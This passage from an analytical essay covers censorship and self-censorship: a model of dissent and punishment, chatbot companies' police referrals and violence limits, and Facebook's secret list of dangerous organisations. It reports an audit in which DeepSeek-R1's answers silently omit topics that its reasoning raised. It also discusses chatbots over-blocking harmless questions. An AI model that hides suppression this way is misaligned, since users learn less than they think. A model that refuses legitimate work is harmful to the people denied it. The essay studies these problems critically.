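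Censorship can also spread the tools for evading it without making anyone angry. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) studied what happened when China blocked Instagram in September 2014. Millions of people got VPNs to keep using it. Many then used the VPNs to join Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years, and some began reading forbidden political pages on Wikipedia. Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect" and attribute it to habit, since these users had shown little interest in politics and mainly wanted to regain access to their photos.

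Link and Roberts disagree less than they seem to. A journalist who could go to prison has good reason to avoid going near an unclear limit, but someone who only finds a page blocked loses little by trying another route. Most chatbot users are more like the second person. If a company blocks the toxicology student's question about colchicine, the student will probably be annoyed and look elsewhere. A user who fears losing an account full of coursework is more like the journalist, though with much less at stake.

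### A model of dissent and punishment

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, modelled how people weigh speaking freely against the risk of punishment. The authority in the model could be a government, an employer or a social media platform. Five quantities determine what a person does:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Desired dissent, δ (0 to 1) | How much dissent a person would express if nobody punished it |
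| Boldness, β (above 0) | How much the person cares about expressing it, relative to avoiding punishment |
| Tolerance, τ (0 to 1) | The most dissent the authority allows without punishment |
| Surveillance, ν (0 to 1) | The chance that the authority observes even someone who expresses no dissent |
| Severity, ψ (above 0) | The size of the punishment |

The person chooses how much dissent to express, a, which can be anything from 0 to δ. Louder dissent is easier to notice, so the chance of being observed is ν + (1 − ν) × a. The person's utility, or overall satisfaction, is

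U = β × (1 − δ + a) − punishment.

Under uniform punishment, anyone whom the authority observes going over the limit loses ψ, however far over they went. Each additional unit of dissent above the limit brings β in satisfaction and costs ψ × (1 − ν) in expected punishment. Both rates are constant, so there's never a reason to stop partway. The best choice is either to stay at the limit, τ, or to express everything, δ. Expressing everything is better if

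β × (δ − τ) > ψ × (ν + (1 − ν) × δ).

The left side is the satisfaction gained by going over the limit, and the right side is the expected punishment. Solving for δ shows that a person defies the authority only if β is greater than (1 − ν) × ψ and

δ > (β × τ + ν × ψ) / (β − (1 − ν) × ψ).

Under proportional punishment, the penalty is ψ × (a − τ), so it grows with the size of the breach. A person who speaks more loudly is then both more likely to be observed and worse off if it happens. Expected punishment rises faster and faster, and at some point another unit of dissent costs more than it is worth. Setting the extra satisfaction, β, equal to the extra expected punishment, ψ × [ν + (1 − ν) × (2a − τ)], gives the stopping point:

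a* = ½ × [τ + (β − ν × ψ) / ((1 − ν) × ψ)].

People whose desired dissent is below a* express all of it. Those who want to express more than a* hold back to a*, or to the limit if a* is below the limit.

Suppose that τ = 0.1, ν = 0.2, β = 1.2 and ψ = 1. Under uniform punishment the threshold for defiance is 0.32/0.4, or 0.8. A person with a desired dissent of 0.6 would gain 0.6 by going over the limit and expect to lose 0.68, so they stay at 0.1. For a person at 0.9, the gain is 0.96 and the expected loss 0.92, so they speak out. Under proportional punishment a* is 0.675, so the person at 0.6 says everything and the person at 0.9 holds back a little. The last two columns repeat the calculation with perfect surveillance (ν = 1), under which the authority observes everything:

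| Desired dissent | Uniform, ν = 0.2 | Proportional, ν = 0.2 | Uniform, ν = 1 | Proportional, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Imperfect surveillance makes it worthwhile to hold back partway, because someone who speaks more quietly is less likely to be noticed. Perfect surveillance removes that advantage. Under proportional punishment, people then express everything if their boldness is at least as great as the severity of the punishment, and otherwise stay at the limit. In the example, boldness is 1.2 and severity is 1, so the most discontented person speaks more loudly under perfect surveillance.

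This qualifies a prediction by Daymude and colleagues, who expect Russia's more intrusive internet monitoring to cause more self-censorship than China's, all else being equal. They assume that both countries punish proportionally, and in that case the prediction follows only for people whose boldness is lower than the severity of the punishment. They also assume that both countries punish harshly, so the prediction may well hold, but they did not test it against data.

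Daymude and colleagues then let the authority choose its policy. It wants to minimise dissent, but also to avoid punishing people. Its ideal policy is to tolerate nothing, observe everything and threaten a penalty so severe that nobody dares to speak and it never has to punish anyone. In simulations, an initially moderate authority made small random changes to its policy and kept those that better served its combined aims. It usually silenced timid populations almost completely, but when people were bold enough early on, it tended eventually to tolerate nearly everything.

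### What the model leaves out about unclear rules

Under the most repressive policy in the model, everyone knows that the authority forbids all dissent and knows the penalty. Vagueness gives the authority no advantage because the model barely represents uncertainty about the rule. In the main analysis, people know the authority's tolerance, surveillance and severity exactly. An appendix lets them misjudge all three, but they act as if their estimates were correct. A person who is sure that the limit is 0.4 therefore behaves like one who thinks it is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6.

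A small extension shows why this matters. A person has a desired dissent of 0.6 under uniform punishment, with β = 1.2 and ν = 0.2 as before. If they are sure the limit is 0.4, they speak at exactly 0.4, whether the severity is 1 or 2. If they think limits of 0.2 and 0.6 are equally likely, they can stay at 0.2, which is safe in both cases, or speak at 0.6 and risk punishment. Speaking at 0.6 brings an extra 0.48 in satisfaction, and the expected punishment is half of 0.68 × ψ. If the severity is 1, the expected punishment is 0.34, so they speak at 0.6. If the severity is 2, it is 0.68, so they stay at 0.2.

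The same uncertainty therefore makes this person bolder in one case and quieter in the other. Link's argument seems to depend on harsh penalties as well as vague limits, and the Chinese state can impose both. The extension leaves out dislike of uncertainty itself, which would make people more likely to stay silent even when penalties are mild. It also assumes that people weigh probabilities, which Penney doubts.

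### Missing words in DeepSeek's answers

Chinese censorship now also reaches people through chatbots, where they may not notice it. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, audited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In February and March 2025, they asked the model in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, an organisation that archives material censored in China.

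The model rarely refused openly. Four requests produced an error message and eight produced a blank reply. In 72 further cases, about 11% of the total, the written reasoning contained at least one keyword from the question but the final answer contained none. These answers mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. None of the 20 comparison topics, which included global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II, produced a refusal or an answer of this kind.

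Qiu and colleagues also looked for subtler omissions. They gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, had it write the answer one might expect from that reasoning, and compared this with R1's actual answer. On questions about particular events, R1's answers more often lacked words such as "transparency", "policy" and "fact". On broader questions, they more often contained words common in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, such as "innovation".

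The keyword test is stronger evidence than the comparison with V3, a different model that would have worded many answers differently even without censorship. An answer can avoid every keyword and still address the question, but the examples that Qiu and colleagues give are plainly off the subject. The audit doesn't show whether the suppression came from training or from a separate filter, and later DeepSeek models may behave differently.

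A user would probably notice an answer on the wrong subject, but might assume it was a mistake. Users are even less likely to suspect censorship when an answer discusses a disaster without mentioning who was responsible. DeepSeek made the model's reasoning available, so a careful reader could have compared it with the answer, but most people presumably read only the answer.

Hidden suppression of this kind isn't a chilling effect, because people can't fear a restriction they don't know about. They ask freely but learn less than they think. Telling users about a restriction would let them look elsewhere, but it could also make them angry or cautious. A company that cared only about how many questions people asked might therefore prefer not to tell them, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how well a policy serves its users.

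### What carries over to an AI company

The worst penalty an AI company can impose is usually the loss of an account, although it can also report a conversation to the police. In the extended model, mild penalties and vague limits tend to make people bolder, so most users with a passing question would probably ask it. Someone who needs the account for their job has more to lose and might react more like Link's scholars.

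A chatbot company's aims also differ from those of the authority in the model, which treats all dissent as harmful and so benefits whenever people silence themselves. The company wants to stop poisoners, but it earns money from toxicology students and gains nothing by scaring them away. It may still choose a vague rule for other reasons, such as leaving itself room to respond to new kinds of misuse.

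Competition should also limit the damage. If one chatbot refuses to answer a student, the student can try another or open a textbook, whereas a historian of China can't do the same fieldwork in another country. But competition protects users less if they can't tell which company flags fewer harmless questions, because they then can't choose it for that reason. If they expect every company to watch them in the same way, they may not bother to switch.

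The gateway effect could carry over to chatbots. If several chatbots refuse to help someone with a novel about a poisoning, that person might learn to run a downloaded model at home. That model may have few restrictions and nobody monitoring it, and the person can keep using it for other questions. No study has measured whether refusals have this effect on chatbot users. If they do, it is a drawback of blocking too much that a clearer policy page wouldn't remove.

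Control parables can arise wherever people see a penalty but get no official explanation, even without a prison or a state. Suppose someone writes on a forum that a chatbot company closed their account after they asked about poisons. They may not know the real reason, or may leave out a message in which they threatened a neighbour. A toxicology student who reads the post could reasonably conclude that the subject is forbidden. The company usually can't correct the story without revealing a customer's private conversations, but it could publish invented or anonymised examples of what does and doesn't lead to a ban.

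## Police referrals of chatbot conversations and what users do in response

The most serious action a chatbot company can take against a user is a police referral, a voluntary report of the user's conversation to law enforcement. OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might make such reports, and said in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 in three months. Chatbot companies publish too little for users to estimate their risk of being referred. Surveys suggest that many people misunderstand what happens to their chats, but the surveys don't show whether news of referrals has stopped anyone from asking a lawful question.

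### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a long post about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, discloses what the company does when it detects users who are planning to harm others. OpenAI sends their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company may tell the police. The passage doesn't mention telling the user.

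OpenAI treated suicide differently, saying it was "currently not referring self-harm cases" to the police because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. Two months later, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). Those who read the whole passage had reason to worry less about a police visit, though "currently" meant the policy could change.

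Someone who saw only the headlines might have been more frightened. Noor Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that OpenAI had "quietly" made the announcement and that people were incensed, including one who brought up Stalin. The angry comments show that some users heard the news and disliked it, but not that anyone stopped confiding in ChatGPT, and people who complain loudly may be the least likely to censor themselves.

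American law explains some of OpenAI's wording. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars providers from volunteering the contents of people's messages to the government. Stanford CIS (2026), a research centre on internet law, concludes that the Act covers both a user's prompts and a chatbot's answers. But the Act has an emergency exception, which lets a provider disclose messages if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception doesn't require providers to report anything, so each company has to decide what counts as an emergency.

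The legal scholar Theodore Christakis (2026), in the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points out that lawmakers designed this framework for email and messaging, but companies now apply it to chatbot conversations, which are unusually intimate and hard to interpret. An email threatening a colleague at least has a recipient. A person who tells a chatbot that they could kill their boss may be planning something, drafting a short story or just venting.

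### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. The previous June, OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account linked to the shooter for breaking its policies. It did not tell the police, because it judged that the account didn't meet its threshold for a report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised, according to AllMind's news summary *OpenAI chief apologizes for not reporting shooting suspect to police*.

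This is the strongest case for referrals. Wilkins (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that OpenAI's systems had flagged the chats for human review months before the attack. The company had therefore noticed the danger in some form and banned the user, but a ban only protects the company's own service. Police could have visited the user or checked for weapons, though it is unknown whether they would have done so or whether it would have prevented the attack eight months later.

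In April 2026 OpenAI published a fuller account of its process, *Our commitment to community safety*. The threshold for a police referral is now an "imminent and credible" risk, with flexible criteria for deciding when a case meets it. "Credible" is no looser than the August 2025 wording, so any loosening must come from the criteria. Flexible criteria make sense for preventing attacks, since a person planning one may never type a date or a target, but they also make the threshold harder for users to predict.

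In a hypothetical example, reviewers look at 1,000 alarming conversations, and 10 of the people involved would go on to attack someone. Under a strict test, which requires a named target and a date, the reviewers report 50 people, including 5 of the 10. Under a looser test, they report 300, including 9 of the 10. The looser test identifies four more attackers but raises the number of harmless people reported from 45 to 291. Many people would accept that to prevent four attacks, but it looks worse if the police respond to each report with an armed raid instead of a phone call. Christakis lists an armed police call-out in Strasbourg among the three episodes that show what is at stake in referrals.

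Companies mostly face pressure to report more users, because victims' families, the press and politicians find out when a company fails to report a killer, while nobody finds out when a frightened person decides not to mention violent thoughts to a chatbot. AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Violence-Reporting-Failures-May-2026* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI employees were worried in May 2026 that the company was still failing to alert the police to violent plans. A company under this pressure will probably lower its threshold for reporting over time, even if it never announces a new one.

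### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026". It gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), which quotes the post at length. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI also gave no earlier figure for comparison. The announcement therefore doesn't show whether referrals rose after Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

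Even without further detail, the total number of referrals is useful because it sets an upper limit on how many people OpenAI wrongly reported. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the total was close to 200, OpenAI made about one referral for every 4.5 million weekly users, so someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes has practically no chance of a police visit.

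That average is a poor guide to the risk for a user who writes about violence. That user needs to know how many similar users OpenAI reported. In the earlier rule for when people ask, p is now the chance of a mistaken referral and L is the harm it does. Suppose 2 million people wrote about violence that quarter for harmless reasons, and OpenAI mistakenly referred 100 of them to the police. Their p would be 1 in 20,000. If the harm of a police visit is 10,000 times the benefit of an answer, the expected loss is half the benefit, and they should ask. But a person who guesses that p is 1 in 1,000 expects a loss ten times the benefit and doesn't ask. OpenAI could correct such guesses by publishing how many conversations its staff reviewed, how many they referred, and how many of those the police considered groundless.

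Conversations can also reach the authorities through government requests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, along with 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. The 200 referrals in a single quarter outnumber the content requests for half a year. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and one request can cover several accounts, but it suggests that OpenAI's own decisions may now expose more conversations to the police than government requests do.

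### New limits on violence and weapons

The October post also announced restrictions that affect far more people than referrals. OpenAI said they would begin rolling out within weeks.

| New restriction | Whom it affects | A lawful user it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Less detail about past mass attacks, and no reconstructions of the weapons used or how the attackers got them | Everyone, whatever their age or reason for asking | A historian or journalist studying an attack |
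| More cautious answers about information that people could misuse | Users whose recent chats show warning signs of possible violence | Someone who vented about a former partner last week and now has a chemistry question |
| The same caution without any warning signs | Users whom OpenAI predicts are under 18 | An adult student whom the system takes for a teenager |
| Automatic ending of chats, and possibly a temporary pause of the account after several | Users who seem to be fixating on violence | A crime novelist who returns to the same murder every day |

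The first restriction is strict but fairly clear. It applies even to details available elsewhere online, so a historian who has read the post knows to consult newspaper archives instead. This makes the chatbot less useful to the historian, who nonetheless has little reason to fear asking.

ChatGPT's answers are much harder to predict when a restriction depends on what the user wrote in other conversations. A student who asks about colchicine may get a less detailed reply because of an angry message they have forgotten. They can't avoid this by wording the question carefully, and might reasonably decide never to express anger to ChatGPT. The restriction could therefore discourage people from talking about their feelings, even though its purpose is to limit information about weapons.

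OpenAI limits the firearms information it gives teenagers even when a question "appears harmless", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. A 16-year-old who hunts with their family will get less help, a tradeoff OpenAI presumably considers worthwhile. OpenAI is at least open about this tradeoff, but an adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager may not realise why the answers are poor.

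Account pauses, the last restriction, could reduce fear if OpenAI explains them well. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the pauses as temporary and as a response to several such chats. A user who knows that milder steps come first has less reason to fear that one dark conversation will lead to a ban or a police report. OpenAI can still refer a user to police without taking those steps if it sees an imminent threat.

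### The Florida arrest and Anthropic

In autumn 2026, police in Bonita Springs, Florida, arrested a woman who had allegedly told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. She was charged with a second-degree felony for making a written threat of violence. According to the local broadcaster WINK News, whose report Wilkins summarises, Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the chats, an employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the police.

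Wilkins quotes no statement from Anthropic, so this description of its reasoning comes from local reporting. The sheriff told reporters that the woman had admitted using Claude like a "diary". If that is accurate, she apparently didn't know that employees could read what she wrote, even though OpenAI's disclosure had made headlines more than a year earlier. A policy can deter people from speaking freely or from planning violence only if they have heard of it.

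The case can be read as a success, because the police reached someone who may have been dangerous before anyone was hurt, or as a warning that people who write to a chatbot as they would to a diary may face a felony charge. Only a court can settle which reading is fairer, since that depends on what she wrote and whether she meant it, but other users will hear about the arrest long before a court rules. Wilkins's article includes the line "Watch what you tell Claude", which could begin a control parable of the kind Hassid found among Chinese journalists. Readers could conclude that it is dangerous to threaten a sheriff's office or to mention violence to Claude.

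Anthropic could make the first lesson more likely by publishing its threshold, which its usage policy leaves out. OpenAI has published more, describing several stages of review in which staff can dismiss a flag as low risk or pass it on for closer examination. When it bans someone, it aims to cut off access immediately, closes the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

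OpenAI also says that most enforcement happens directly between the company and the user, "making clear they have crossed a line". This gives users notice of a ban, but notifying them of a police referral is harder, because a warning could help them hide a weapon or provoke them to act sooner. A company could wait some months and then tell people whose cases came to nothing, so that they could complain about a mistake, although an appeal that restored their account would not undo the report to the police.

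Christakis found in June 2026 that, across the industry, the criteria for referrals, their number and their error rates were almost entirely hidden from the public. OpenAI has since disclosed its total for the third quarter. Error rates matter more to a nervous user, and they would also show how well reviewers distinguish plans from fantasies.

### Who might stay silent

The people with the most to lose from an unclear threshold are often those a conversation could help. A new mother, for example, may be frightened by unwanted thoughts of harming her baby. Such thoughts can be a symptom of an anxiety disorder, and she may have no wish to act on them. A chatbot could tell her so and encourage her to see a doctor. But what she needs to type resembles a confession, and she may fear losing her child as well as her account. Her potential loss, L, is so large that even a tiny probability of it,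 p, could keep her from asking.

OpenAI's exception for self-harm doesn't cover her, because her thoughts are about someone else. It also doesn't clearly cover a person who is suicidal and furious with a former partner. The company could help by publishing examples of what it doesn't report, such as unwanted thoughts, past anger and fiction.

EFF, an American digital rights group, predicts that people would be "chilled in their use of AI systems" without privacy protections, and says the police should need a warrant to get chat logs. Its examples of sensitive prompts include how to get abortion pills, how to protect oneself at a protest and how to escape an abusive relationship. The prediction is plausible, but EFF doesn't measure the effect. A warrant requirement also wouldn't prevent a company from voluntarily reporting an emergency.

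Researchers also worry about the "reverse-prompt warrant" that Christakis describes, with which police could ask a company to identify everyone who had entered a particular prompt. After a colchicine poisoning, for example, they might ask for the names of all local users who had asked about fatal doses. A toxicology student with an innocent question would be on that list, and no threshold that the company published for its own referrals would protect them. Chatbot conversations have already been cited in 12 public court cases over two years, according to a Washington Post review reported by TechSpot.

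Users who try to protect themselves by using temporary chats or deleting conversations may also be taking more risk than they realise. Several chatbots offer temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history and out of training data. But Christakis (2026), in the first part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, notes that companies generally still keep these chats for a short time and may look at them to prevent abuse. Deleting a conversation doesn't always remove it either, since one that staff have reviewed can remain on file for up to three years afterwards.

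### What surveys show about chatbot users

The first part of Christakis's study compares how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek handle consumers' conversations. Christakis read the companies' privacy policies, help pages and on-screen warnings between 1 and 23 February 2026, before OpenAI described its process in April. The comparison covers what the companies tell people and doesn't audit what they do. Two French research programmes partly funded the work.

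All five companies reserve the right to have staff read conversations, but only Google's Gemini warns users of this on screen. It advises them not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Christakis recommends that every company show such a notice and, where feasible, tell users when it sends a conversation for review. The notice would be easy to add. Telling users about a review could alert a dangerous person, though a company could exempt the few cases it refers to the police.

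Christakis also asserts that uncertainty about confidentiality makes users censor themselves, avoid the most valuable uses of chatbots, or reveal too much because they wrongly feel safe. The study doesn't measure any of these reactions. Christakis counts both silence and oversharing as evidence that the boundary is unclear, so almost any behaviour would fit the claim, which makes it hard to disprove. A more specific version would predict which users hold back, for instance that people who have just read about an arrest might ask fewer personal questions than people who haven't.

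The surveys that Christakis cites are about attitudes:

- Consumer Reports, a non-profit consumer organisation, surveyed more than 2,000 American adults for a report of January 2024. It found that 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information, and only 5% accepted the sale or sharing of data for purposes such as targeted advertising.
- Deloitte, a consultancy that sells advice on AI and data security, surveyed nearly 4,000 American consumers in 2024. Among those who used generative AI, 62% were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot.
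- A British study found that 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. Christakis attributes this figure to one paper in one footnote and to a different paper in another, so it needs checking before anyone relies on it.

None of these figures measures how many people withheld a question. Someone can object to a company storing health data and still ask a chatbot about a rash. In Deloitte's survey, the other 38% of AI users may have feared exposure or preferred a doctor. The two American surveys also predate OpenAI's August 2025 disclosure, so they can't measure reactions to it.

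Christakis also cites research suggesting that people share intimate information with chatbots at least as readily as with other people, partly because they feel anonymous and expect no judgement. That fits the Florida woman's diary and the interviews described earlier with American women who worried about censorship but went on asking about reproductive health. If most users feel this safe, self-censorship may be limited to a fairly small group who follow the news or have a lot to lose, though they might be the people with the most pressing questions.

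### Testing whether referrals silence people

None of this research compares what people asked before and after they learned about police referrals. The closest thing to usage data is ChatGPT's total number of weekly users, which grew from 800 million in October 2025 to more than 900 million the following February. The disclosure of August 2025 evidently didn't cause a mass departure, but people could easily have asked fewer sensitive questions even as the number of users grew.

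OpenAI could look for such a fall in its own records. It already estimates the share of users whose chats show signs of suicidal planning. It could publish weekly figures for that share since early 2025, along with similar figures for thoughts of harming others. Researchers could then fit a trend before and after the disclosure, as Penney did with Wikipedia. They would have to account for OpenAI making GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT the same month, since people may talk differently to a new model for reasons unrelated to the police.

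After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, people probably asked chatbots more questions about mass attacks out of curiosity, which could hide any new caution. A study should therefore track subjects that were not in the news, such as unwanted thoughts or abusive partners. It could also compare Canada, where the story was presumably biggest, with countries where fewer people heard about it. If questions on these subjects fell only in Canada, that would be good evidence of a chilling effect, but it wouldn't show whether users feared an unclear threshold for police referral or disliked having strangers read their conversations.

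A recent product might help to separate the effect of being watched from the effect of unclear rules. In May 2026, according to Christakis, Meta introduced a WhatsApp mode in which it can't read users' conversations with its AI. That removes most of the burden of being watched and any chance that Meta's reviewers will refer a chat to the police. If people raised many more sensitive subjects there than in ordinary chats where they fully understood the referral rules, clearer rules alone would not be enough to reassure them. Meta couldn't count those subjects itself, so researchers would have to ask volunteers to share their chats, and the people most afraid of being read would probably refuse.

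## Facebook's secret list of banned organisations and TikTok users' coded language

If a chatbot company publishes its criteria for reporting users to the police, people who mean harm can read them too. Social media companies faced this objection before AI companies did. Facebook published much of its moderation guidance in 2018 but kept its list of banned organisations secret, and TikTok users have invented coded words to get past rules they can only guess at. Secrecy didn't prevent evasion on either platform, but we have no good measure of how much more evasion publication would cause.

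### Facebook publishes its guidance

In 2017 the Guardian published leaked documents that appeared to be Facebook's internal instructions to its moderators. According to CJR's *Facebook pulls back the curtain on what kinds of speech it tolerates* (2018), the documents caused an outcry, partly because they allowed threats of violence against women and children if the threats weren't too specific. Facebook already had public Community Standards, but its moderators worked from more detailed guidance that users couldn't see.

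Facebook published that guidance in April 2018 and announced that users could, for the first time, appeal against decisions on individual posts (Bickert, 2018, *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*). It had already published its rules, and the guidance added much of its interpretation of them. The 27 pages contained no new rules (Lev-Ram, 2018, *Facebook Tries to Bring More Transparency to Opaque Set of Guidelines*).

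If publication helps evaders, evasion should have risen after April 2018, but there is no known measurement of this. Counts of removed posts wouldn't settle the question, because a fall could mean that people were following the rules or hiding breaches better. Comparing the periods before and after that date would also be difficult, because evaders had been able to read some of the guidance since the Guardian's leak a year earlier, and the new appeals would have changed how many removals Facebook reversed.

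Facebook's later decisions suggest that publication did it no great harm. In February 2021 the company hesitated to define "praise" and "support" for a dangerous group because the definitions might help people evade enforcement. By July it had published them, with examples, according to Facebook (2021). It would probably have been slower to do this if it had suffered a wave of evasion after 2018, though it was also under pressure to explain itself and may have accepted some evasion as a result.

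The same update describes a kind of evasion that published exceptions could encourage. Facebook allows bare breasts in posts about breast cancer, and it had seen people mention "breast cancer" or "cervix cancer" in other posts containing nudity to confuse its systems, so it couldn't train its classifiers to ignore every post with those words. An AI company that published examples of permitted questions would face the same problem. But Facebook doesn't say how common the trick was, and anyone could guess, without reading the guidelines, that a medical phrase might help.

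In 2021 Facebook began telling some users whether a person or an automated system had decided to remove their post, and tracked whether this openness led to more repeat offences and appeals. It had not finished the analysis by that November. The result would be useful to chatbot companies, which also have to decide how much to say in a notice.

### The list Facebook kept secret

Facebook's policy on dangerous individuals and organisations bans thousands of groups and people from the platform and limits what other users may say about them. Facebook published the policy but not the names, so users could read that praise for dangerous people was forbidden but could not find out whom Facebook considered dangerous.

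In October 2020 a Facebook user shared a quotation, wrongly attributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, about appealing to emotions instead of to intellectuals. The user meant it as a criticism of Donald Trump, and friends' comments suggest that they understood this. The user had posted the same quotation two years earlier, and Facebook's "memory" feature had prompted them to share it again. This time Facebook removed it without telling the user which rule they had broken.

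The user took the case to the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its moderation. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations don't. The Board's *Nazi quote* (2021) explains that Goebbels was on the secret list and that Facebook treated any quotation from a listed person as support unless the post itself made clear that it wasn't. Moderators didn't look at the comments. The Board had the post restored and asked Facebook to publish the list, or at least examples from it.

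The Goebbels case is a better argument for publishing how Facebook interprets its rules than for publishing the names on its list. Most people could guess that Facebook considers Goebbels dangerous, but far fewer would guess that it counts quoting him without comment as support. Facebook's 2021 definitions provided some of that interpretation, explaining that users could report on, condemn or neutrally discuss listed groups if their intent was clear.

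In a later case about Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdish militant group PKK, the Oversight Board still argued for a public list, saying it would help users make their intent clear. This seems right, because users who don't know someone is on the list have no reason to add a disclaimer.

On 12 October 2021 a copy of the list appeared anyway. The Intercept's *Revealed* reproduced a snapshot of more than 4,000 entries, along with the guidance that told moderators how to apply it. Facebook had sorted the entries into three tiers:

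| Tier | Main types of group | What other users may say about them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terrorist, hate and criminal groups | Neutral or critical comments, but no praise, even for non-violent activities |
| 2 | Armed groups that mainly attack governments, such as Syrian rebel factions | Praise for non-violent actions, but no substantive support |
| 3 | Groups that repeatedly use hate speech or seem close to violence, including many American militias | Anything they like |

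### Meta's reasons for refusing

Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta that same month. In November, Meta (2021) closed the Board's request as "No Further Action" and declined to publish even examples. It had already said that disclosure could endanger its staff and make it harder to keep up with adversaries. Brian Fishman, then its policy director for counterterrorism, had told The Intercept that the company also wanted to limit legal risks.

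The list had been online for a month by then, but in explaining its refusal, Meta mentioned no attack on staff or increase in evasion since the leak. Either could still have happened. The update covers April to September, so Meta may have made the decision before the leak, and a month is a short time to notice a change.

The argument about evasion is weak for well-known groups. They learn they are banned when Facebook deletes their pages, and nearly 1,000 of the entries came from a sanctions list that the US Treasury publishes. The argument is stronger for small or new groups. A group that has just changed its name could check the list, see that the new name isn't on it, and know that it can operate for now. Meta could have published the names of well-known groups and withheld those of small or new ones.

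Outsiders cannot easily judge the danger to staff. A drug cartel might well retaliate against a company's local employees for publicly calling it dangerous, but Facebook gave The Intercept no details of any specific threat. The danger is also a weaker reason for secrecy about groups that governments have already named, since a company confirming the label would hardly provoke them.

Fishman didn't explain the legal risk, but a charity or business could presumably sue Facebook for calling it dangerous. Just Security's *So What Does Facebook Take Down* urges Facebook to acknowledge that its listing decisions are its own. That would make the company more accountable, but it could also make a lawsuit harder to defend against, because Facebook couldn't blame the US government for the label.

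In 2024 the Board asked only for the number of entries in each tier and how many Meta had added and removed in the past year. Meta refused this too, explaining in its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* that people could misinterpret the figures without seeing the full list. SMEX, a digital rights group, called this an excuse, since Meta is the one withholding the list. Fear of evasion can't justify the refusal, because knowing how many groups are in Tier 2 doesn't help anyone get round a ban.

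Meta did disclose how a group can get off the list. The group must have given up violence and hate, must not be a symbol of either, and must not appear on certain US government lists of terrorists and drug traffickers. Outsiders can therefore tell that any banned group on those US lists will stay banned. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta was still considering whether to explain how it compiles a related list of banned symbols, and how much detail it could give while protecting its internal systems.

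### Discussing a group without knowing it is listed

Suppose someone wants to thank the Palestinian Relief and Development Fund, a British-based aid organisation, for delivering food. The Intercept found the charity in Tier 1 of Facebook's list, where Facebook forbids praise even for non-violent activities. The person has no reason to expect trouble, so the list's secrecy doesn't deter them from posting. But if Facebook removes the post, the person may decide that it is risky to mention any Palestinian charity, even one that isn't on the list.

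In the European Union, the Digital Services Act now entitles a user whose post is removed to a statement of reasons. The statement could stop them from drawing too broad a conclusion about what is banned, but it comes too late to help them decide whether to post.

Knowing that a group is listed isn't enough either. The leaked list classed the Oromo Liberation Army, an Ethiopian rebel group, as a Tier 2 "violent non-state actor". Under the leaked rules, users could mention the group and even praise its non-violent actions. Yet some Oromo users said they couldn't even name it on Facebook, according to Global Voices' *Facebook’s ‘Dangerous Individuals and Organizations’ list concerns Oromo users in Ethiopia* (2021). Either they thought the rule was stricter than it was, which calls for a clearer explanation, or Facebook was enforcing it more strictly than its guidance required, which calls for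 better moderation.

Facebook had openly announced its ban on the Taliban, but it still removed a news outlet's report on the Taliban's announcement about education for women and girls. The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) overturned the removal. In May 2021 Facebook also deleted Palestinians' posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem because staff confused the mosque with a listed organisation that had "Al-Aqsa" in its name. A public list wouldn't have prevented that mistake, but it would have helped users understand and contest it.

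Changing a rule can do more for users than publishing a list. Meta used to remove the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", whenever it referred to someone on the list, even in news reports. The Oversight Board says this led to the unfair removal of posts by millions of users. In 2024 Meta agreed to remove such posts only if they contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, or broke another rule. People could then use the word in more contexts without knowing who was on the list.

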